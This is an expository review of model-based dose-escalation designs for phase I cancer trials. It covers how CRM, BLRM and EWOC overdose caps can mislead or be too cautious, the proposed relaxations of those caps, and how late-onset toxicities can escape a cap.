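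Treating more patients at doses 1 and 2 would not reveal the mistake, because the true curve and the mild curve predict the same results at those doses. The extra data would instead push the calculated probability that dose 3 is an overdose towards zero.

Now suppose three patients receive dose 3 and all have DLTs. The average toxicity at dose 3 rises only to 0.36, while dose 2's is 0.22. Dose 3 is still closer to the target, so the basic CRM would give it to three more people. The cap would return the trial to dose 2, because the overdose probability is now 0.83. But it didn't prevent the first three patients from receiving dose 3, because it used the same wrong curves as the CRM.

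Investigators who suspect a sudden rise could add the true curve as a fourth possibility. If they gave it a prior probability of 10% and each of the others 30%, the overdose probability at dose 3 after the same twelve patients would be 39%, and the cap would rule out that dose. But no result at doses 1 and 2 can favour the mild curve over the new one, so the overdose probability would never fall below 25%, and investigators could never try dose 3, even if the drug were mild.

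### The order in which patients join

A trial with a suitable curve can still go wrong because it is small. Oron and Hoff simulated 1,000 CRM trials for each of six toxicity curves. Each trial had 32 patients in cohorts of two, six dose levels and a target toxicity rate of 30%. On one curve that the model fitted closely, about 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first received the MTD on average, but in 14% of the trials no more than two did. On another curve, the starting dose was the MTD, but in a fifth of the trials the CRM moved away from it at once and never returned.

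To find the cause, Oron and Hoff took a fixed set of 32 simulated patients, each with a personal threshold above which a dose would cause a DLT, and shuffled the order in which they joined. The results varied almost as much as before. Depending on the order, a trial could treat most of these patients at the MTD or hardly any of them.

Oron and Hoff blame the rule that every cohort gets the dose currently estimated to be best. After the first few patients, each new result changes the estimate only slightly, so the trial tends to stay at the dose the early results favored. In about half of the simulated trials, the CRM had chosen the same dose five times in a row by the eighth cohort, and in 80% to 90% it had done so by the twelfth. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have found the right dose. A two-parameter design varied just as much and settled even sooner, so the remedy from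 2008 does not solve this problem.

The prior also matters. When the highest dose was the true MTD, the CRM identified it in 29%, 41% or 7% of trials, depending on which of three priors Oron and Hoff used.

A French trial in children shows how much one patient's result can affect the dose. Its investigators used the CRM to look for a dose at which treatment would fail in only 10% of patients, so here a failure led to a higher dose. The treatment failed in the first child, and the trial went straight to the highest dose and was still there after ten successes in a row. Calculations showed that the dose would have come down only after 14 successes. Oron and Hoff attribute part of the delay to the prior guess of a 0.1% failure rate at the highest dose. With a guess of 1%, eight successes would have been enough to lower the dose.

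Oron and Hoff prefer up-and-down designs, which use only the most recent results. One version raises the dose after two patients in a row at the same dose have no DLT and lowers it after every DLT. They compared it with the CRM in 2,000 simulated trials, each with 25 patients, seven dose levels and a different random toxicity curve.

| Share of trials | CRM | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct MTD | 53% | 51% |
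| Gave at least half of the patients the MTD | 43% | 12% |
| Gave fewer patients the MTD than an even spread over the doses would | 29% | 14% |
| Had ten or more DLTs | 5% | 3% |

In these simulations, the CRM produced many more very good trials than the up-and-down design, but also about twice as many poor ones, so its average performance is a weak guide to what will happen in any one trial. Trials with many DLTs were rare under both designs, so the results do not show that the CRM routinely overdoses people.

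### What defenders of the method reply

Defenders of the CRM usually compare it with the 3+3 design. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, argue that designs with a memory need fewer patients and treat more of them at or near the MTD. In their 2019 guide, Wheeler and colleagues say that the slow uptake of the CRM puts trial participants at risk. Oron and Hoff also consider the 3+3 design poor at finding the MTD, but they and the defenders disagree about whether the CRM is better than other simple rules.

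O'Quigley and Conaway do not expect the curve to be accurate at doses away from the MTD. If a dose is too toxic, further DLTs will raise the estimate of its toxicity until the trial moves to a lower dose. This argument is convincing for a trial that starts near the MTD. It is less convincing for one that starts nine levels below its estimated MTD, as the 2008 trial did, because nearly all the early data then come from doses where the model was not expected to fit. The correction also depends on more patients having DLTs.

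Cheung responds by checking designs against criteria such as coherence, because simulations that report only averages can miss bad behaviour. The 2008 case supports this, since Neuenschwander and colleagues found that their new design and the CRM performed similarly overall in simulations. Anyone comparing averages would probably not have foreseen the recommendation of 40 mg.

*The Randomized CRM* (2014) changes the method itself, choosing doses partly at random to overcome the lasting influence of early results. Oron and Hoff tested a different randomized design, by Azriel and colleagues, and found that its results varied just as widely from trial to trial.

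Larger trials can be much more stable. *Robustness Assessment of Oncology Dose-Finding Trials Using the Modified Fragility Index* examines a trial of the drug AUY922 that used the BLRM with an overdose cap and treated more than 70 patients, which few phase I trials do. Two of the first seven patients at 40 mg per square metre had DLTs, but the calculated probability that the true DLT rate exceeded 33% was below 25%, so the trial continued at that dose. None of the next nine patients had a DLT, and the investigators eventually recommended 70 mg. Changing that recommendation would have taken ten more patients at 70 mg, all with DLTs.

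### Limits that do not depend on the curve

A ban on skipping doses works even if every curve in the model is wrong. Two trials that the M.D. Anderson cancer centre published in 2004 suggest how much the ban can matter. Both used the one-parameter CRM with a target of 30%. The first, in sarcoma, banned skipping. Four patients received lower doses, then all 23 remaining patients received the third of four doses, and seven of those 23 (30%) had DLTs.

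The second was the trial of imatinib and docetaxel for prostate cancer, which is also on Iasonos and Wages's list of problem trials and had no such ban. After six patients received 30 mg of docetaxel per square metre a week without a DLT, the trial jumped three levels to the top dose of 45 mg. Three of the four patients given that dose had DLTs. The investigators cut the cohort short and went down to 35 mg, where five of six patients had DLTs, and then to 30 mg, where three of six did. In all, half of the 22 patients had DLTs. The missing ban was probably not the only cause. The trial also used cohorts of six, and its prior guesses of the DLT risk rose gently from 7% to 53%. When the guesses rise that gently, small changes in the estimates lead to large changes in dose.

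Models with two parameters need the ban too. *A207 NBG* calculates that if the trial began with three patients at 2.5 mg and none had a DLT, its version of the 2008 design would recommend 50 mg next, twenty times the starting dose. With the overdose penalty added, the design would recommend 75 mg. The penalty lowered the recommended dose after two DLTs, but here it enlarges an increase that was already far too large.

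Some later trials wrote such limits into their protocols. *Phase 1 study of GSK3368715, a type I PRMT inhibitor* (2023) used the design of Neuenschwander and colleagues, and a protocol amendment limited each dose increase to 50 mg. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (2022) describes a trial that combined the experimental drug M1774 with niraparib. Besides an overdose cap, the trial had rules against more than doubling the dose of M1774, changing more than one element of the treatment at a time when escalating, and raising either drug's dose after any DLT in the current cohort.

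Clinicians also usually make the final decision. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods* (2024) describes experts considering the toxicity estimates and the recommended dose before they decide. Lorand (2017), a statistician at the drug company Novartis, presents the BLRM as one of several inputs, alongside milder side effects, interrupted treatment, drug levels in the blood and signs of benefit. A doctor can notice that both patients given a dose have just been harmed, even if the fitted curve puts the risk at that dose at 16%.

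But doctors can also overrule a model in the wrong direction. When Oron and Hoff recalculated the prostate cancer trial, they found that under the model the last cohort would have received 25 mg, and the MTD would have been 25 mg. The investigators gave 30 mg and recommended 30 mg, at which the model's final estimate of the DLT rate was 43%. Nobody in the trial had received 25 mg, and the consulting statistician could not recall why they had overruled the model. In the 2008 trial, the investigators protected patients by giving a quarter of the recommended dose, but they waived their own ban on skipping dose levels to reach it. A protocol that let clinicians lower the dose but never exceed the model's recommendation or the limit on each dose increase would keep most of the protection that their judgement offers, but would make the trial slower.

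## When does the cap make a trial too cautious, and how has it been relaxed?

Suppose a trial has treated twelve patients, three at each of its four lowest doses, and none has had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Most doctors would expect to go up a dose. In an example from Zhang, Chiang and Wang (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control*, the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) with a 25% overdose cap does not allow it. The dose ladder runs from 10 to 800 mg and roughly doubles at each step, and the acceptable range of DLT rates is 16% to 33%. After the twelve patients, the model gives these probabilities for the doses around the current one:

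| Dose | Patients so far | DLT rate below 16% | 16% to 33% | Above 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 mg | 3 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| 200 mg | 0 | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 400 mg | 0 | 34% | 19% | 47% |

The next dose, 200 mg, is slightly more likely than not to be too low. But its 29% probability of being too toxic exceeds the cap, so the next cohort gets 100 mg again. Zhang and colleagues call this "frustratingly conservative". The decision is easier to defend than that suggests, since nobody has received 200 mg and only three people have received 100 mg. The wide spacing between doses is also partly responsible. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a dose 1.5 times the current one might fall within the cap even though a doubling does not.

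### How long the delay can last

In the three-curve example, the cap allowed dose 2 after three patients at dose 1 had no DLT. Suppose the trial then treats more and more patients at dose 2, still without a DLT.

| Patients at dose 2, none with a DLT | Overdose probability at dose 3 | Chance of such a run if the drug is mild |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.24 | 39% |

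A 25% cap allows dose 3 only after nine patients have taken dose 2 without a DLT. If the drug is mild, the best dose is dose 4, and all nine get a dose with a 10% risk of a DLT although the investigators would have accepted 30%. One DLT makes the wait much longer. A DLT at dose 2 is twice as likely under the middle curve as under the mild one, so a single DLT doubles the odds of the middle curve against the mild one. It takes about six more patients without a DLT to cancel that out.

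The cap also applies only to the total probability of an overdose, whether slight or severe. After six patients, that probability is 0.32, and almost all of it comes from the middle curve, on which dose 3 has a DLT risk of 35%, only two percentage points above the limit. The harsh curve, on which the risk is 60%, has a probability of less than 4%. Many investigators would accept those odds if they saw them written out.

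### The 2018 simulation

Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018) call capped designs "excessively conservative" in *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel phase I trial designs*. They generated 1,000 random toxicity curves and simulated 2,000 trials on each, with six doses and 36 patients per trial. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) and the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) were safe, but both designs identified the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) about as rarely as the 3+3 design did.

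Zhou, Yuan and Nie then removed the cap from the BLRM, which became both the most accurate and the most dangerous design in the comparison. This is probably their most useful result, because it suggests that the logistic curve could find the MTD and that the cap accounted for both the design's safety and its poor accuracy.

Even with a model, letting a trial skip doses raised the risk of overdosing half of its patients by about five percentage points. Model-based designs also failed to lower a clearly toxic dose in 8% to 55% of cases. These designs can be slow both to raise and to lower the dose because they fit one curve to all doses, so results at other doses influence each decision. Interval designs such as BOIN largely avoid the delay in lowering a toxic dose by using only the results at the current dose.

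Yuan co-invented BOIN and the keyboard design, which compete with EWOC and the BLRM, so it matters whether other groups find the same thing. Liao and colleagues, who were promoting their own hybrid design, also found that the BLRM rarely picked the right dose, especially when the lowest dose was the MTD. They suspect the 25% rule was the cause, because it tended to stop escalation early. When the lowest dose is the MTD, a few early DLTs can push even that dose over the cap, leaving the trial with no dose to give.

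Random curves may also put the BLRM at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues note that the BLRM's curve depends on the size of each dose in milligrams, while two popular ways of generating random curves use only the order of the doses. They therefore treat simulations with such curves as a stress test. Real drugs presumably have more regular toxicity curves, though nobody knows how much more regular.

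### Cautious compared with what?

A CRM trial aims at one target rate, but the original BLRM had only an acceptable range. Zhang and colleagues say that practitioners often mistake the top of that range for the target. Comparisons of how cautious the two designs are mean little unless both aim at the same rate. A BLRM with a limit of 33% will look very cautious next to a CRM with a target of 33%, because the BLRM counts any rate above the CRM's target as an overdose. The difference will be smaller if the CRM's target is 25%.

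The paper by Zhang and colleagues drew a comment from Iasonos and Wheeler (2022) and a later reply from Yang, Cheng and Lin (2024), *On the Relative Conservativeness of Bayesian Logistic Regression Method*. Yang, Cheng and Lin treat the conservativeness of the standard BLRM as relative and propose adding a dose-switching rule to improve the design. Lin had already used a rule of that name in an earlier design with Yin, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Under that earlier rule, if the evidence that some dose is the MTD is overwhelming, the next patient receives it even when the overdose rule forbids it. A rule like this keeps the cap early in the trial, when the evidence is weak, and sets it aside later.

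Ji, Lewinger and colleagues (2019) criticize EWOC more harshly. In *Improvements to the Escalation with Overdose Control design*, they compared it with a restricted version of the CRM and concluded that EWOC has several weaknesses that make its original form impractical. Their modified versions of EWOC did better in some respects but were sensitive to the choice of prior. The restricted CRM performed more consistently across different toxicity curves, and they consider it possibly the better general choice. Sensitivity to the prior also matters for the fixes described below, most of which still need a well-chosen prior.

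EWOC's inventors and its critics compare it with different designs. Rogatko and colleagues found in simulations that EWOC performed better than accelerated titration, but this is compatible with the criticism, since a design can outperform a simple rule and still perform worse than the CRM.

According to Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher (2024), many clinicians have the opposite complaint and often see designs like the BLRM as less conservative than the 3+3 design. Nizzardo and colleagues responded by making the model count side effects too mild to be DLTs as warnings of trouble at higher doses. Both complaints can be right, because a capped design may give too little of the drug on average across many simulated drugs and still recommend a jump in dose that alarms the doctor in a particular trial.

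Research groups that favour different designs agree that a fixed 25% cap reduces accuracy. The loss varies greatly with the assumptions, and whether it is too large depends on how the investigators weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other.

### Who pays for caution

An overly cautious cap first disadvantages the patients who receive weak doses. Zhang and colleagues simulated a drug whose DLT rate rises from 5% at 100 mg to 23% at 200 mg and 58% at 400 mg, making 200 mg the right dose. The average trial using the BLRM treated about 36 patients, and 24 of them received less than 200 mg, including 14 at 100 mg. Nine patients received the right dose and fewer than three received more.

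Too much caution also harms later trials. With that drug, about a third of the simulated trials used all 45 available patients without selecting an MTD. When the BLRM did select a dose, it was the right one 88% of the time, so the harm was mostly in the extra patients and time used.

When a drug's toxicity started to rise at lower doses, caution often led the BLRM to select too low a dose. The drug's DLT rate was 15% at 50 mg, 29% at 100 mg and 48% at 200 mg. The BLRM selected 50 mg as the MTD in 39% of trials and the correct dose, 100 mg, in only 32%. A phase II trial would then often test half the dose it should. If the drug's benefit rises with the dose, some phase II patients would lose part of that benefit, and the company might abandon a drug that works.

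These losses are easy to overlook because a cancer that grows on too weak a dose looks like the ordinary course of the disease, whereas doctors record a DLT and may meet to discuss it. Simulations of phase I designs also rarely include what happens when a wrong dose is used in later trials, so their results usually leave out the largest part of the losses.

All of this assumes that higher doses work better, which is a safer assumption for chemotherapy than for targeted drugs. If a targeted drug already works fully at half the MTD, a patient "underdosed" at that level loses no benefit and avoids some side effects. Simulations that score designs by how often they find the MTD therefore overstate the downside of caution for such drugs.

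### A higher cutoff

The simplest fix is to raise the 25% cutoff. Guo, Kent and colleagues (2024) recommend a value between 30% and 40% in *Optimization of EWOC principle in BLRM design for phase 1 oncology trials*. In their simulations, the BLRM with this higher cutoff identified the correct MTD about as often as BOIN, mTPI and the keyboard design, with similar control of overdoses. Guo, Kent and colleagues describe the added risk of overdosing as minimal.

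A cutoff of 30% would allow 200 mg in the trial at the start of this section, where that dose had an overdose probability of 29%. In the three-curve example, 30% would change nothing, but 35% would allow dose 3 after six patients at dose 2 instead of nine. The extra risk in that case is mostly that of a 35% DLT rate, so it seems worth taking.

But a higher cutoff also relaxes the cap for severe overdoses. If the 32% had belonged to the harsh curve, the same change would have exposed the next cohort to a 60% risk, and the calculation would have been the same. Zhang and colleagues also used a 30% cutoff in all their simulations, and most patients in the BLRM trials still received doses that were too low. Moving from 25% to 30% is therefore unlikely to resolve the complaint.

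Investigators can also choose the cutoff for each trial. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of M1774 and niraparib in which the statisticians left the cutoff open at first, then set it by simulation. This takes more work than reusing the 25% cutoff from an earlier protocol, but it lets the doctors see how many overdoses each cutoff produces in the simulations before choosing one.

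### Counting underdoses as well

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to something missing from the BLRM. EWOC's loss function penalizes both overdoses and underdoses, and so do the rules behind BOIN and mTPI. The BLRM's cap limits the probability of an overdose and puts no limit on the probability of an underdose. They propose four rules that can override the cap. The first compares the two probabilities at the current dose *i* and raises the dose by one level if

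$$\alpha \, P_i(\text{under}) > (1 - \alpha)\, P_i(\text{over})$$

With α at 25%, the dose goes up when the current dose is more than three times as likely to be too low as too high. In the example with twelve patients, the probabilities are 0.777 for too low and 0.037 for too high, a ratio of about 21, so the next cohort gets 200 mg.

This rule doesn't use the overdose probability at the next dose. In the three-curve example, with the same acceptable range, suppose that three patients at dose 1 and three at dose 2 have had no DLTs. Dose 2 has a 56% probability of being too low and a 10% probability of being too high, so the next cohort gets dose 3. Dose 3 has a 44% probability of being too high, and the rule would still choose it if that probability were 90%.

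The second rule corrects this. It compares the probability that the current dose is too low with the probability that the next dose is too high, multiplied by the ratio of the two doses:

$$P_i(\text{under}) > \frac{d_{i+1}}{d_i}\, P_{i+1}(\text{over})$$

The example with twelve patients still passes, because 0.777 is more than 2 × 0.290. In the three-curve case, the rule would forbid doubling the dose and allow only a next dose less than about 1.3 times the current one. The third and fourth rules modify the first two by dividing each probability by the width of its interval, as mTPI does.

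The table compares the ordinary cap with the first rule for the two simulated drugs described above, whose MTDs are 200 mg and 100 mg. Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of each drug.

| | First drug, cap only | First drug, with the rule | Second drug, cap only | Second drug, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct MTD | 56% | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| No MTD after 45 patients | 35% | 14% | 19% | 11% |
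| Patients below the MTD | 24.1 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 14.8 |
| Patients at the MTD | 9.0 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Patients above the MTD | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| DLT rate | 12.9% | 16.4% | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in overdoses as slight and call it a reasonable compromise. For the second drug, the number of overdosed patients more than triples, and with the third rule it rises to an average of 4.2. But the absolute numbers remain small. With the first rule, for each additional patient treated above the MTD, about five fewer patients receive too low a dose of the first drug, and about three fewer for the second. An investigator who considers one overdose as bad as three underdoses would still accept the rule, but only narrowly for the second drug.

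The gains were smaller on random curves. With the same acceptable range, the ordinary design found the MTD in 45% of trials on one set of curves and 43% on the other. The four rules raised this to 47–54% on the first set and 44–52% on the second. The second rule gained the least on both sets, and it is the only one that compares the next dose's plain overdose probability with the benefit of going up. Some of the improvement therefore comes from taking risks that the cap was meant to prevent.

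### Changing the measure of a good dose

Mozgunov and Jaki, in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, have no cap at all. They start with the CRM, which picks the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target, and change the meaning of "closest". For a DLT probability *p* and a target θ, their penalty is

$$\delta(p, \theta) = \frac{(p - \theta)^2}{p^{a}\,(1-p)^{2-a}}$$

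The design averages this penalty over the posterior and gives the dose with the smallest average. Lower values of the constant *a* make the design more cautious. When *a* is twice the target, the design behaves almost like the ordinary CRM.

Suppose the target DLT rate is 30% and two doses have estimated rates of 20% and 40%. The ordinary CRM ranks them equally because both are ten points from the target. With *a* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.031 for the lower dose and 0.034 for the higher one, so the next patient gets the lower dose. The penalty also grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so, unlike a cap, it counts a possible DLT rate of 90% as far worse than one of 35%.

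However, the penalty also grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so the design avoids doses that are almost certainly harmless. This probably explains why, in the previous section, adding the penalty raised the recommended next dose after 2.5 mg from 50 mg to 75 mg. The penalty needs to be combined with a ban on skipping doses, which its inventors used when they replayed a real trial.

That replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because its result depended on which patients were in the first cohort. It used data from a trial of everolimus in breast cancer, with three regimens and a target of 30%. The ordinary CRM treated 21 patients, ten of whom had DLTs, before stopping the trial for toxicity. The new rule stopped it after nine patients, four of whom had DLTs. But the real trial had only six patients on the lowest regimen, three of them with DLTs, and Mozgunov and Jaki assigned the three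 without DLTs to the first cohort. When the new rule sent a later cohort back to that regimen, only the three patients with DLTs were left, so the trial was certain to stop. With any other first cohort, the two designs made the same decisions.

Their simulations are more convincing. In one set, with six doses, 30 patients and a target of 25%, trials using the new rule with *a* = 0.3 averaged 6.2 DLTs, compared with 7.0 for the CRM, and the two methods were about equally accurate. A second set used ten toxicity curves from earlier work on EWOC, 40 patients and a target of 33%. The most cautious version, with *a* = 0.1, caused about as many DLTs as EWOC but chose the correct dose 68% of the time, compared with roughly 52% for EWOC.

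Two other designs in this comparison are relevant to the cap. One was a version of the BLRM that chooses doses by a loss function, with a double penalty for the most toxic range and no 25% cutoff. It was nearly as accurate as the CRM, which fits the result Zhou, Yuan and Nie got by removing the cap. The other simply chose the dose closest to the target without exceeding it. Only the new rule and EWOC, at their most cautious, caused fewer DLTs, and the simple rule was about as accurate overall as a much more elaborate version of EWOC.

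### A feasibility bound that rises to one half

That more elaborate version relaxes EWOC's feasibility bound during the trial. The bound starts at 25% or less and rises to 50%, at which point patients receive the median of the posterior distribution for the MTD. This schedule is meant to keep doses cautious while little is known and bring them to the best estimate of the MTD later.

A rising bound also helps investigators choose which dose to recommend at the end of the trial. If the bound stays at 25%, the dose that the next patient would have received is deliberately lower than the best estimate of the MTD. They could recommend the median instead, but it may be much higher than any dose a patient has taken. In their 2017 paper on feasibility bounds, Wheeler and colleagues simulated trials with a fixed bound and found that recommending the next patient's dose tended to underestimate the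 MTD, while recommending the median tended to overestimate it.

Designs differ in how the bound rises. Chu, Lin and Shih increase it by the same amount after every patient until it reaches 50% halfway through the trial. Tighiouart and Rogatko use the schedule from the ABR-217620 trial, which keeps the bound at 25% for the first nine patients and then raises it by five percentage points per patient. Both schedules raise the bound regardless of the results, so a higher bound can raise the dose straight after a DLT, which violates coherence.

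Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, proved that raising the bound on the probability of overdose can lead to a higher dose right after a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and calculated how large the increase must be. A DLT raises the probability that the patient's dose was an overdose. If the bound rises by more than that probability did, the next patient gets a higher dose. In one simulated trial, the 24th patient received 260 mg per square metre and had a DLT. The probability that this dose was an overdose rose from 25% to just under 30%, so a new bound of 30% would have raised the dose. For the 11th patient, the bound would have had to rise to 34%, because each result still changed the posterior substantially. With a strong prior, 30% was typically enough by the tenth patient.

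Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander therefore let the bound rise only after patients without a DLT. For the patient after the first *n*, it is

$$\alpha_{n+1} = \min\left\{0.50,\; \alpha_{\min} + (0.50 - \alpha_{\min})\,\frac{n - 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i}{S}\right\}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient *i* had a DLT and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the number of patients without a DLT, excluding the first patient, because a DLT in that patient would have stopped the trial. The bound reaches 50% when this number reaches the constant *S*.

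To choose *S*, the investigators decide when the bound should reach 50% if everything goes as expected. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one third, they might choose the halfway point. Of the 19 patients after the first, two thirds should have no DLT, so *S* = 19 × ⅔ = 12⅔.

Suppose the bound starts at 25%, and one of the first seven patients has had a DLT. Five patients count towards the increase, and the eighth patient's bound is

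$$0.25 + 0.25 \times \frac{5}{12\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.35$$

The cap would be 37% with no dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) and 31% with three. It would be 33% under the schedule of Chu and his co-authors, regardless of the number of DLTs, and still 25% under Tighiouart and Rogatko's.

If the seventh patient has the DLT, the number of patients and the number of DLTs both go up by one, so the numerator and the bound stay the same. EWOC with an unchanged bound never raises the dose after a DLT, so the new design doesn't either.

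EWOC's loss function penalizes an overdose three times as heavily as an underdose when the bound is 25%, 1.9 times as heavily at 35%, and equally at 50%. This is uncomfortable because the 30th patient is no less vulnerable than the third. The best defence is that the posterior is narrower by then, so overdoses should be smaller. But the guarantee on their number becomes much weaker. If the bound rises on schedule and every patient receives exactly the calculated dose, the expected number of overdosed patients in a 40-patient trial is about 17, compared with about 10 under a fixed bound of 25%.

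The formula also gives every patient without a DLT the same weight. Five such patients at very low doses relax the bound as much as five near the MTD, although they provide less evidence about the next doses.

### What the rising bound gained

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander tested the design by simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten toxicity curves, based on a trial of 5-fluorouracil. They scored accuracy with an index that equals 1 if a design always selects the right dose and falls further when the selected doses have DLT rates far from the target.

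When the trials used six fixed doses, all the designs with rising bounds scored at least 0.90 on five of the ten curves, while EWOC with a fixed bound did so on three. The rising bounds also produced less bias in the estimated MTD, except on one curve that started at a 30% DLT rate and rose slowly. They caused more DLTs on average than the fixed bound, although the difference was slight with six fixed doses.

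The fixed bound gave the fewest patients the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) on eight of the ten curves. On the other two, the lowest dose was the MTD, and the fixed bound gave it to the most patients, 66% and 40%. Its caution is useful when a drug is more toxic than expected, which investigators can't know in advance.

The toxicity-dependent bound never raised a dose after a DLT, and the other rising bounds did so very rarely. Under Tighiouart and Rogatko's schedule, when doses could take any value, between 0.1% and 0.42% of the increases in the bound led to a higher dose after a DLT. The extra dose averaged 3.5 mg per square metre across the designs that allowed this. With six fixed doses, the rate was at most 0.02%, but each of these dose increases was a full step of 50 mg.

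These rates are low mostly because of when the bound rises, despite Wheeler's warning that an increase of four or five points can be enough to raise the dose after a DLT. Tighiouart and Rogatko's bound rises between about the tenth and the fourteenth patient. At that stage in Wheeler's example, it took an increase of eight to eleven points to raise the dose after a DLT. The same schedule would be riskier later in the trial or with a stronger prior. The toxicity-dependent bound was about as accurate as the others and barely more difficult to use, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk of incoherence.

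### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals have mostly changed the model rather than the cap. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (2025) adds a third parameter to the BLRM for trials that test a drug alone and then with another, so that results from the single drug also inform the doses of the combination. In simulations, the design found acceptable doses about as often as two comparable approaches, but selected overly toxic doses less than half as often. If that result holds up in practice, this is a better improvement than raising the cutoff, because the extra safety comes from using more of the data.

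*Advancing Model-Assisted Design in Phase I Trials through Bayesian Dose-Response Model* (2025) adds a dose-toxicity curve to interval designs such as BOIN. This made MTD selection about 6% more accurate on average, and more than 10% more accurate in some situations. Model-based and interval designs are becoming more alike, so asking which family is safer is less useful than asking which rules a given trial applies.

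The 25% cap is still in use despite criticism. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* (December 2025) calls the two-parameter BLRM the predominant method in the recent literature. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* (2026), which tested an antibody that directs immune cells to breast, ovarian and endometrial tumours, allowed a dose for new patients only if the calculated risk of overdosing was below 25%. The investigators also considered laboratory results, drug levels and other safety data.

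## Which harms can an overdose cap fail to see?

An overdose cap uses the recorded dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) to rule out doses that look too dangerous. Even with a perfect model and prior, it can't limit harm that the trial doesn't count as a DLT, either because the harm appears after the observation period or because it falls outside the protocol's definition. Several people can also have a severe reaction before doctors have seen the first case.

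### Side effects that come late

Most phase I trials look for DLTs only in the first cycle of treatment, although patients often go on to have several more. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of severe (grade 3 or 4) side effects appeared after the first cycle. Side effects can take even longer to appear with drugs that stimulate the immune system. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports that, among 576 people with melanoma who took nivolumab, the median time before a side effect appeared ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems, whereas the first cycle generally lasts 28 days.

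A trial can therefore stay within its cap at every step and still end with a recommended dose that many patients can't take for long. This may have happened in the ceritinib trial, where most patients at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) later had to take less.

Observing patients for longer is the obvious remedy, but it slows an ordinary continual reassessment method (CRM) trial, which has to wait for each cohort's results before treating the next. With a six-month observation period, ten cohorts would take five years. In *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000), Cheung and Chappell proposed the time-to-event CRM (TITE-CRM) to avoid this wait. In their simulations, it was about as accurate and safe as the CRM, and it shortened a trial that could have lasted 12 years to between two and four years.

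### Partial weight for unfinished observation

The TITE-CRM gives each patient a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A patient who has had a DLT counts fully. van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, give the usual weight for everyone else as the share of the observation period they have completed, so a patient three months into a six-month period has a weight of one half. The likelihood of a dose-toxicity curve is then

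$$L = \prod_{i} (w_i\, p_i)^{y_i}\,(1 - w_i\, p_i)^{1-y_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the DLT risk that the curve gives for patient *i*'s dose, and $y_i$ is 1 if that patient has had a DLT and 0 otherwise. The weight makes sense if DLTs are equally likely at any time in the period. Halfway through, a patient has then faced half of the risk, and the chance of no DLT so far is 1 − *p*/2.

In the three-curve example, suppose three patients at dose 1 are halfway through their observation and none has had a DLT. The likelihoods are 0.975³ = 0.927 for the mild curve, 0.95³ = 0.857 for the middle one and 0.90³ = 0.729 for the harsh one. The harsh curve's posterior probability is 0.290, compared with 0.244 after full observation with no DLTs. A 25% cap would therefore forbid dose 2 until the three patients were about 94% of the way through their observation.

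The weights can also rise unevenly over time. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial that added the drug olaparib to radiotherapy and chemotherapy and observed patients for a year. The investigators expected about half of the DLTs in the first three months, so a patient who reached three months without a DLT had a weight of 0.5, instead of the 0.25 that an even rise would give.

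Overdose caps can use this kind of data too. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* extends EWOC to take into account when toxicities occur.

### When patients enrol faster than toxicities appear

The three patients in the example were too few to open dose 2. Seven patients who were also halfway through observation without a DLT would be enough, because they would lower the harsh curve's probability to 0.237. But if this drug causes DLTs only in the second half of the observation period, those seven patients provide no evidence against the harsh curve. Its probability should then remain at the prior value of one third, yet the cap would still approve dose 2.

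An overdose cap is more likely to miss late toxicities when patients enrol quickly. Thall (2010), in *Bayesian Models and Decision Algorithms for Complex Early Phase Clinical Trials*, considers a trial that enrols six patients a month and observes each for three months. About 18 people would join before the first had finished, and Thall calls any rule that relies on completed observations "virtually useless" at that pace. The time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM) can make decisions at that pace, but they may be poor. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (2011) found that when patients enrol quickly and toxicities come late, the TITE-CRM raises the dose too aggressively and exposes a considerable number of patients to toxic doses. In simulations based on a brain tumour trial, modified rules, including one that pauses enrolment, made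 the method much safer and kept its accuracy acceptable.

There are several ways to decide when to pause. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest working out the next dose twice, first as if every patient still under observation will have a DLT and then as if none will. If the dose is the same both times, there is no need to wait. The method in *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials* suspends enrolment when the predicted risk to future patients is too high. CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer, takes the simpler precaution of requiring the first three patients to complete its 24-week observation period before anyone receives a higher dose.

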